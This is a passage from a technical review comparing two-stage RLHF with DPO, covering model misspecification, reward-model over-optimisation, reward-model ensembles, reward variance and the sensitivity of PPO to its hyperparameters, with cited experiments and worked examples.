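### Models that cannot fit their target

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, isolate this problem by assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. Error can then come only from misspecification, which means that a model can't represent what it has to learn. They judge each policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

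| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Two-stage at least as good | Either can win; equal if both models can express the same rewards |

The two-stage advantage in the lower left comes from the second stage, which selects the policy with the highest average reward among those available. DPO selects the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the choices, which may be a different policy.

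Shi and colleagues show the difference with three responses. A and B have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives all three the same probability. The policy's features for C are the average of its features for A and B, so its probabilities must be proportional to e^t, e^−t and 1, where t is its only adjustable parameter. It can make C rare only by strongly favouring either A or B. With β at 0.1 and t at 3, A gets 95%, B 0.2% and C 4.7%, for a net reward of 0.86, against 0.67 for the reference model. Two-stage RLHF can find this improvement. DPO stays at the reference model whatever the value of β, because raising A above C pushes B equally far below C, and the preferences for A and B over C cancel out.

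Online DPO, which collects new pairs from the current policy, can also fall short of the two-stage result when the policy has such a limit. If the reward model has the limit and the policy does not, the reward model gives all three responses the same score, so two-stage RLHF leaves the policy unchanged, while DPO reaches the optimum.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee showed in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) that DPO can also leave the policy worse than it was before training. They describe DPO as a search for the reward closest to the true one among those the policy can express, where each comparison counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. The result depends on these proportions only when the policy can't express the true reward. Their example uses the same one-number policy as above, but A, B and C now have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The results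 below assume β is 1 and data is unlimited.

| | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare A with C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare A with B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| Two-stage, with exact rewards | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

When most pairs compare A with C, DPO correctly learns that A is better than C. But the policy can make A more likely than C only by making B, the best response, less likely. This happens even with full coverage, since the reference model gives every response a probability of one third. Song and colleagues' proof that global coverage is also sufficient for DPO can therefore apply only to policies flexible enough to fit the preferences. The result in the two-stage row depends on a reward model that learns all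 three rewards exactly. A reward model with the same limitation as the policy would make the same mistake as DPO.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which gives every response in the training data an extra adjustable number to account for whatever the policy cannot express. It also adds a hyperparameter, the weight on a penalty that restricts those numbers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The model answered 39% of the questions correctly after AuxDPO, 27% after DPO and 25% before either. The gain is consistent with misspecification hurting DPO in practice, but the comparison covered only single-stage methods, so it can't show whether a reward model would have helped as much.

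Shi and colleagues tested their own predictions on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, with three random seeds per experiment. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and its scoring layer. Two-stage RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and lost when only the reward model was weak. These results support the predicted directions, but the researchers created the weaknesses themselves, so the experiments don't show which of their cases applies to ordinary training.

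### Is judging simpler than generating?

Reward models and policies usually share an architecture and a starting checkpoint, which suggests that one-stage and two-stage methods should perform equally well. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that they do if both models can express the same rewards and, where there is a reference model, the policy can express the optimum. They also argue from information theory that the additional stage can only lose information, because a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, and the responses that the policy samples later come with no new human judgements.

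Their experiments contradicted the prediction. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. After tuning offline DPO at length, they used the DPO loss and the same settings for both methods. The offline version trained on human preference pairs. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same human pairs ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the online version's summaries. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already completed offline DPO, without new human data.

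Swamy and colleagues explain this by arguing that judging is easier than generating. A model can judge a path through a maze just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to generate one it has to choose the right turn in every cell. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the first stage will find a fairly simple reward. The second stage then has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches through all policies. They proved that the two-stage result is the best-fitting policy within this smaller set, provided the policy can express the optimum for the learned reward. In this account, the reward model adds the assumption that the true reward is simple, which helps only when it is correct.

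Shi and colleagues give one reason why DPO's target is more complicated. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy chooses one token at a time. The best probability for an early token therefore depends on the reward of every possible continuation and on how likely the reference model is to produce each one. As a result, a reward that depends on very few features can require a policy that depends on many.

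They proved this for responses of two tokens, where part of the reward depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, a reward model that exploits this has an estimation error of the order of k log(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of the order of d/n. For 1,000 features, 50 that matter and a million pairs, these errors are 0.0003 and 0.001, again ignoring constants.

The theorem requires a training method that limits the reward model to a small number of features and has to identify which ones to use. A method that penalises large weights needs less computation, but its guaranteed error is of the order of √(k log(d)/n), or 0.019 in this example, compared with 0.001 for DPO. The proof of DPO's minimum error requires roughly d² pairs or more, and with that many pairs the guaranteed error of the penalty method is always higher than that minimum. The proven advantage of two-stage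 training therefore depends on the feature-limiting method, which teams don't use to train neural reward models. However, in Shi and colleagues' tests with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, a reward model trained in the ordinary way outperformed DPO's implicit reward when data was scarce.

Other explanations for the gap remain possible, and Swamy and colleagues tested several. If online training helped only by supplying more examples, adding prompts should have helped too, but nearly tripling the data barely improved the results. They accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it, partly because earlier work found that adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO did not close the gap completely. In support of their own explanation, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as ones the same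 size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries takes relatively little capacity. This evidence comes from one task, and their explanation predicts that a reward model will bring little benefit where judging is as hard as generating.

### What exact optimisation leaves out

Most of these proofs assume a solver that always finds the optimum. The learning rate, number of epochs, clip range, critic and random seed affect how close a run gets to the optimum, so they have no effect when the solver is exact. Of the settings listed earlier, only β, the choice of pairs and the capacity of the models appear in the results. The proofs therefore can't show which method is easier to tune. They also favour two-stage RLHF by assuming that its second stage succeeds, although most of the pipeline's settings are there to make that stage work.

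Nika and colleagues partly relax this assumption by replacing the solver with gradient steps. Their proof for DPO uses a learning rate proportional to 1/β², so the learning rate and β would have to change together. They analyse the two-stage pipeline using a simplified policy-gradient method with no clipping and no critic, so the result does not show how sensitive PPO is to clipping or the critic.

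The convergence guarantees are also too slow to match practical training. For DPO with 100,000 pairs and β at 0.1, the error bound takes about a million steps to fall by a factor of 2.7. In batches of 64, that is about 640 passes through the data.

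## Experiments on the reward-modelling phase

Most of the proofs in the previous section assume that the first phase finds the reward model that best fits the preference pairs. In practice, the result depends on the model's size, data, learning rate and random seed, and the second phase then optimises the policy against that model, including its errors. Since 2022, researchers have measured how much these factors affect the policy.

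### A reward model in place of people

Plotting over-optimisation requires measuring true quality at many points in training and for many reward models, which would take a very large number of human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

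They optimised using PPO without a KL penalty, starting from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and using best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

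$$\text{best-of-}n:\ \ d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: }\ d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The best-of-n formula passed a real test, because the team chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL value that is safe for one method says little about the other.

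Gao and colleagues link b mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if the longer answer is always better in the training pairs, the reward model learns to score length highly, and optimisation keeps lengthening answers after extra length has stopped helping.

For PPO, larger proxies had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so the gold score peaked later and higher. The formula puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). Because a/b is in the exponent, small changes in the reward model can move the peak substantially. If a is three times b, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 55, and lowering b by 10% moves it to 106. These values are illustrative, but they show why a stopping point tuned for one reward model may not suit its replacement. Policy size mattered less, as the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters,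 the only two sizes tested.

More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons didn't raise the gold score above that of a single pass, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out.

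In these runs, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues, who mostly used default PPO settings, warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

The effect of reward-model size persists in much larger models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of several sizes. The policy scored best on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, when trained with the largest reward model, which had 72 billion parameters, after a correction for style. The 7-billion-parameter reward model mainly made the answers longer. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, the policy scored about 3% higher with the largest reward model than with the smallest, while results on code differed by less than 1%.

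### Reward models that differ only in their seed

Reward models can also differ when only the random seed changes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

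These reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. At 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on an assistant's replies (standard deviation 0.6 points). But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both tasks. PPO widened the differences, especially with a weak KL penalty. Held-out accuracy does not reveal these differences because held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, from which PPO's responses increasingly diverge.

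One remedy is to combine several reward models, so that an error in one has less effect. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different seeds, which changed the order of the data and the starting weights of the scoring layer. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

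The method of combining reward models' scores can change which response ranks higher. If one response gets scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 from five reward models, and another gets 1.5 from all five, the first has the higher average (2 against 1.5), but only because of one outlier. The second has the higher minimum (1.5 against 1) and the higher average minus half the variance (1.5 against 0). With noisy labels, best-of-n sampling over-optimised the average but not the minimum or the variance-penalised average.

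For best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by about 75% with noisy ones. For PPO, the ensembles' cautious scores reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a KL penalty with a small weight (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a β 20 times as large (0.2), which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Reward-model size also affected the second phase. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, the policy improved more slowly, and Coste and colleagues doubled the number of PPO steps from 3,000 to 6,000.

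Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences instead of a gold model's labels, and found smaller benefits from ensembles. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and best-of-n sampling, the summaries chosen by ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds beat the SFT model's summaries 90% of the time. Ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds reached 87.3%, and single reward models reached 85.3%. The best type of ensemble also needs the most compute, because it requires several pretraining runs.

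No ensemble helped with errors that all its members shared. After PPO on the assistant task, about half the replies were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Ensembles also add settings: the number of members, the way of combining scores and sometimes a weight on disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues needed another setting, a penalty that pulled the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Without it, the minimum or median of several reward models' scores would be meaningless, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero.

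Later work has focused on compute requirements. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared network and reported less over-optimisation than with standard PPO. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other options, such as averaging the weights of several reward models, and notes that designs built from many specialised subnetworks usually need more compute to run.

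### What a gold model cannot show

When the gold score falls, the proxy reward model has stopped tracking the gold reward model, but people may or may not judge the responses to be worse. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can differ from what people want, for instance when labellers choose an answer that only appears to do what they intended. If the gold model has learned to favour such answers, a proxy trained on its labels will favour them too, so the policy will produce more of them and the gold score will rise.

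The design also makes the labels unusually clean, because Gao and colleagues' gold model is always consistent, whereas human labellers often disagree. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which reproduces the rate of disagreement but not its pattern, since real labellers can share a bias. The gold model may also misjudge unusual responses, so part of the measured fall could come from its errors rather than the proxy's.

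Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and also with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen that data. The PaLM 2 evaluations showed more over-optimisation after PPO. A judge trained on the same data as the reward model can therefore miss some over-optimisation, and the real peak may come earlier than a gold curve indicates. How much earlier is unknown, because PaLM 2 is also only a stand-in for human judgement.

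### Why accuracy is not enough

Teams usually choose between reward models by their accuracy on held-out pairs. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for this practice, as reward models with the same validation loss gave similar gold scores under best-of-n sampling, regardless of their size and amount of data. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) describes the underlying difficulty as objective mismatch, because the first phase trains the reward model to predict choices, while the developer wants a good policy. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones. It used other high-accuracy models as judges, so it shares some of the weaknesses of a gold-model design.

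In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation. A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. When this variance is low, the policy learns slowly, however accurate the reward model is.

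Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, with A the best and D the worst. The policy almost never gives D. Two reward models, Narrow and Wide, both score responses from 0 to 1.

| | A | B | C | D | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | about 0 | – | – |
| Narrow's score | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 0.0002 |
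| Wide's score | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 5 of 6 | 0.118 |

If each response has its own logit, the basic policy-gradient update raises that logit in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the average. Narrow's average score is 0.976, so its push on A is 0.2 × 0.024, or about 0.005. Wide's average is 0.32, so its push is 0.2 × 0.68, or 0.136, which is 28 times as strong. Narrow is perfectly accurate, but it uses almost its whole range to separate D from the rest, which doesn't help a policy that never writes D. For a weaker policy that writes D 80% of the time and A 20%, both reward models push A upwards equally hard, so which one is better depends on the policy.

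The effect of β depends on the spread of the scores, so Narrow would also need a much lower β than Wide. At a β of 0.1, Narrow's policy would stay close to the reference model even with unlimited training.

Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time needed to increase true reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. The proof covers language models in general but assumes exact gradients and very small learning rates.

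The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with an existing reward model as the ground truth. Five reward models differed in the share of their training pairs sampled from the policy, which ranged from none to all. A sixth had perfect accuracy, but its scores were compressed into a narrow range. Training only on the policy's own responses roughly doubled the reward variance, from 0.31 to 0.63, but cut accuracy on public-dataset pairs from 76% to 63%.

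After one pass of reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the team had built one of them to be accurate but slow to train with, so the negative correlation is partly a result of the design. In the first couple of passes, training with some of the imperfect reward models raised true reward more than training with the ground truth did, because their variance was higher. In longer runs, true reward under these models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, so low accuracy still limits how long training remains useful.

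*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses individual errors in the reward model's scores. A wrong score has little effect if the policy almost never gives that response, and usually does no harm if the score is below the policy's average. Some errors help. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the policy gives them with probabilities of 5%, 45% and 50%. With correct scores, the push on B is six times as strong as the push on A, because B is already common, and training can stall with the policy favouring B. If the reward model wrongly scores B at 0, the policy moves away from B and towards A.

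They used this analysis to build versions of ranking accuracy that weight each mistake by the harm it does. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures typically predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Benchmark scores and PPO results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made a larger-scale comparison between reward models and the policies trained with them. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four.

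The benchmark predicted performance in best-of-n sampling well. Across 113 reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on other tasks when each reward model picked from 16 responses. This fits the theory, since best-of-n uses only the reward model's ranking of the responses, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

The results with PPO were different. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting the policy from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. Six of the reward models also started from that SFT model, used the same preference data, and differed mainly in learning rate and number of epochs.

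| Learning rate | Epochs | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 60.0 | 60.1 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 59.9 | 59.6 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 59.1 | 60.3 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 55.6 | 60.7 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 49.8 | 60.2 |

The reward models' benchmark scores span ten points, but the resulting policies differ by only 1.2 points. Two reward models trained with the same learning rate and number of epochs produced policies 0.8 points apart, so most of the 1.2-point difference could be chance. Changing the reward model's learning rate twentyfold made no clear difference to the policy. Training the reward model for extra epochs also made no clear difference, despite the usual advice to stop after one.

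The starting model mattered much more. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored between 69.4 and 72.9 on the benchmark, higher than any built on a Tulu model, but the policies trained with them averaged only 54.5 to 56.4. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in later training. Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap. Two reward models built on Tulu, but trained only on a dataset whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, led to averages of 57.0 and 58.5. The only other reward models that led to averages this low or lower were very bad ones that the team had trained on reversed preferences.

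Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any decline after the peak and may make PPO look less sensitive than it is. A team that stopped at a fixed step could see larger differences. The nine tasks mostly test skills such as mathematics and coding, so they may not detect the padding and list-making that Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

*R-Align* (2026) gives an example of a much larger difference. It compared two generative reward models (language models that evaluate responses in writing), Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which performed similarly on standard reward-model benchmarks. Each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same settings, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, code and instruction-following tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Qwen3-14B belongs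 to the same model family as the policy, so Malik and colleagues' findings would predict this result, but other differences between the two reward models could also explain it.

### The cost of choosing a reward model

Accuracy does not rank reward models reliably, and the best β differs between them, so a full search has to test every reward model with every β. For example, three learning rates, three numbers of epochs and three seeds give 27 reward models, and trying five values of β with each takes 135 PPO runs. If the ranking were reliable, a team could tune the two phases one after the other, keeping only the most accurate reward model and running PPO five times. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models but ran PPO with only 17.

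Screening reward models before PPO can reduce the number of runs. A team can measure reward variance using only samples from the policy, with no new labels. Variance is not a sufficient test on its own, because in Razin and colleagues' comparison of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance was also inaccurate, and policies trained on it gained proxy reward without a matching gain in true reward. Checking accuracy on the policy's own responses requires new labels.

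Malik and colleagues' results suggest that teams could more simply train the reward model from their own SFT checkpoint, on prompts like those PPO will use, and spend little effort on its learning rate. The researchers advise teams to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. This approach would remove much of the search within one project, but the team would have to train a new reward model whenever it changed the policy's starting checkpoint. DPO avoids the nested search because each training run produces a policy the team can evaluate directly.

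## Experiments on the reinforcement-learning phase

Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so retraining the reward model can make a well-chosen β wrong. In the three-response example used to derive DPO, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 with β at 0.5 gave response A an optimal probability of 0.919. If retraining changed the scores to 2, 0 and −2, β would have to rise to 1 to keep that probability the same.

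| Rewards for A, B and C | β | A | B | C | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.075 | 0.007 | 0.43 |
| 2, 0, −2 | 0.5 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 0.0001 | 0.64 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.25 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 0.0001 | 0.64 |

Bradley-Terry training doesn't bring a reward model's scores to a standard spread. The labels don't fully determine the spread, because a wider gap between the scores in a one-sided pair always lowers the loss. The spread also depends on how long the team trained the reward model, how strongly they regularised it and how clear-cut the pairs were.

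The team can retune β after each retraining or normalise the rewards by dividing them by their standard deviation. Over the reference model's responses, the standard deviation is 0.78 for the old scores and 1.56 for the new ones. After the division, both reward models lead to the same policy, with A at 0.95 when β is 0.5. The team still has to choose which responses to use when computing the standard deviation. As a policy improves, its responses may receive more similar scores, so a standard deviation taken from recent responses would shrink, and the effective β would fall during the run.

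Xu and colleagues ran PPO at several values of β on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using human preferences about dialogue, and scored the results with a separate reward model. The SFT model scored 0.532. PPO scored 0.705 with β at 0, 0.720 at 0.05, 0.718 at 0.1 and 0.629 at 0.2. Halving β from the default of 0.1 made almost no difference, but doubling it lost about half the gain over SFT. By the arithmetic above, a new reward model with half the spread would cause the same loss if the team left β at 0.1.

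*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) reports another case in which a reward model's accuracy did not predict PPO's results. The reward models were about as accurate after 200 steps, a fifth of an epoch, as after a full epoch, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the 200-step version.

### Details outside the algorithm

PPO's own components add to the difficulty. The clearest evidence comes from simulated robots, where training takes little enough compute to repeat many times. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine techniques in the standard PPO code that the original paper barely described or left out. These techniques included rescaling rewards, clipping the critic's updates, lowering the learning rate during training and choosing the networks' starting weights in a particular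 way.

The researchers then added these techniques to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the older algorithm that PPO was meant to simplify, and removed them from PPO. The table gives the average reward on three walking and hopping tasks, with each average taken over at least 80 trained agents.

| Algorithm | Extra techniques | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
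| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On each task, the largest effect of the extra techniques was about two to four times the largest effect of switching algorithms. PPO with the extra techniques but no clipping also did better on all three tasks than PPO with clipping and none of the techniques.

Engstrom and colleagues explain why clipping may not keep the probability ratios between the new and old policies within the intended band. The two policies are identical at the start of each round, so every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect on the first step. A large first step can move ratios far outside the band, where the clipped loss has no gradient to bring them back. The size of the step therefore depends on the optimiser's settings, and the researchers suggest that this contributes to PPO's sensitivity to the learning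 rate.

These agents used networks with two layers of 64 units and started from random weights. A language model starts from an SFT checkpoint and receives one score per response, so a technique that matters for walking robots may not matter for RLHF.

### Collapse, and the settings that delay it

Zheng and colleagues tested PPO's components on a 7-billion-parameter model, mainly using Chinese dialogue data. With a plain implementation, the reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, but people and GPT-4 did not judge the responses better. The policy had settled into fixed patterns that the reward model scored too highly, which the researchers call pattern collapse.

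Three other measurements were warning signs of collapse. Collapsed policies wrote longer responses, moved further from the reference model in KL divergence and had lower perplexity, meaning they were more certain of each next token. A team that picks settings by final reward could choose a collapsed policy, so each candidate needs a separate evaluation, which adds work to every sweep.

Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, one of the techniques from the robot experiments, made no clear difference to training. Subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation and clipping the result to a narrow range did help. With a limit of 0.3 on either side of zero, training was stable for a while, but response length and KL divergence kept rising, which suggested that a longer run would also collapse. Looser limits led to higher rewards later in training, but not to better human evaluations.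 Clipping the advantages had a similar effect, though its limit was harder to set.

The KL penalty was more effective. With a weight of 0.05, it kept training stable for longer. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with an earlier report from Anthropic, which used a weight of 0.001 and found little effect. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because the weights applied to different reward models and a weight of 0.001 may have been too small to matter. A bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied could also stabilise training, but its effect depended heavily on its weight and implementation, and it had no clear advantage over the KL penalty.

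Initialising the critic from the SFT model or from the reward model gave similar results. Training the critic before the policy made the early steps more stable, because an untrained critic's predictions give the policy no consistent direction to follow.

Zheng and colleagues combined the most effective choices in a recipe called PPO-max, which trained steadily for 10,000 steps. It normalises and clips the rewards, applies a KL penalty, pretrains the critic, and clips the critic's loss and the gradients. It also keeps only a small buffer of past responses and mixes in ordinary pretraining text. Most of these steps have at least one setting, so making training more stable also added hyperparameters. The team stopped many of the comparison runs before the runs reached their best results, so the evidence is stronger on early stability than on final quality.

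### Small batches and the fall below SFT

Xu and colleagues report final scores. They started with PPO at a batch size of 64 and added three changes in turn. The first, advantage normalisation, subtracts the batch's mean advantage from each advantage and divides the result by the standard deviation, so the size of the update depends less on the scale of the reward. The second was a larger batch, and the third replaced the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy's weights.

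Only the dialogue task used a learned reward model. On the two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest, the reward came from running the generated code on test cases. On APPS, a program earned 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Scores on both sets are the percentage of problems solved by at least one of several attempts. APPS allowed five attempts per problem, and the CodeContest columns give results for 10 and 1,000 attempts.

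| Method (changes accumulate) | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContest, 10 tries | CodeContest, 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 12.0 |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 15.4 |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
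| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 21.4 |

Plain PPO with small batches made the model much worse on APPS, where it solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, down from 38.6% for the SFT model. On CodeContest, the PPO model did better than the SFT model with 10 attempts but worse with 1,000, possibly because it had become more reliable on a few problems while its attempts had become less varied.

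On dialogue, the same plain PPO achieved 94% of the total gain over SFT, and the three changes together added only 0.012. The worst failures in this ablation occurred where there was no learned reward model, which is evidence against the reward model being the cause of PPO's fragility. But the gap between coding and dialogue could also be partly due to policy size, which was 34 billion parameters for coding and 7 billion for dialogue, and to the separate reward model's score, which may not reflect every improvement in dialogue.

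Each row includes the changes above it, so the rows also can't show the effect of a large batch without advantage normalisation. In a separate test with a 13-billion-parameter policy, larger batches improved results at all three APPS difficulty levels. With the moving-average reference, β weights a penalty on the policy's recent movement instead of its total distance from the SFT model. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed reference holds the policy back on hard tasks. The moving average also adds a hyperparameter, its rate.

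### Settings that interact

*ODIN* (2024) ran a much larger PPO sweep, varying five settings on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. This sweep can show whether the best value of one setting depends on another, which changing one component at a time cannot.

| Setting | Values tried |
|---|---|
| Learning rate, shared by policy and critic | 5 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Clip range | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 |
| β | 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 |
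| Reward clipping limit | None, 2, 4 |
| Responses collected per round | 32, 64, 256 |

The full grid has 324 combinations. A run took about 11 hours on eight A100 GPUs, so the full grid would take almost five months on one such machine. The team did not finish every run at the lowest β. They had already shortened the search by using the same learning rate for the policy and critic and by fixing λ, the setting for advantage estimation, at 0.95.

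The researchers studied response length because a policy can earn a higher score just by writing more. They compared the quality that different settings reached at each length. Without reward clipping, the results depended more on β, and smaller values could do better. Clipping the rewards improved the results for larger values. The best β therefore depended on another setting in the same phase, as well as on the reward model. When rewards were clipped, quality followed no simple trend across clip ranges, since 0.1 and 0.4 both beat the usual 0.2.

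Collecting more responses per round brought no benefit. The sweep always updated the policy on 32 responses at a time, so in a round of 256 responses, 87.5% of the data came from an outdated policy. The result need not contradict Xu and colleagues' finding on batch size, because a larger update batch averages out noise, whereas collecting more responses for small updates mainly makes the data older.

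The same team also tuned ReMax, a reinforcement-learning method with no critic. It had two main settings, β and the learning rate, and the first search covered only eight combinations. Most of the resulting policies produced more than 225 tokens per response, so the researchers added values of β between 0.005 and 0.0095 to get a range of lengths. The search was far smaller than PPO's, but β still needed fine adjustment.

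### Removing parts of PPO

ReMax suggests that much of the tuning burden comes from PPO rather than from using a reward model. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for this view in *Back to Basics*. PPO's safeguards were designed for policies that start from random weights and can change drastically. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so the researchers expected its updates to be much more stable.

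The experiments tested PPO's safeguards separately. PPO relies most heavily on the critic's predictions when λ is 0, whereas it uses the critic only as a baseline when λ is 1. Training reward rose steadily as λ increased from 0 to 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and turning it off did no harm.

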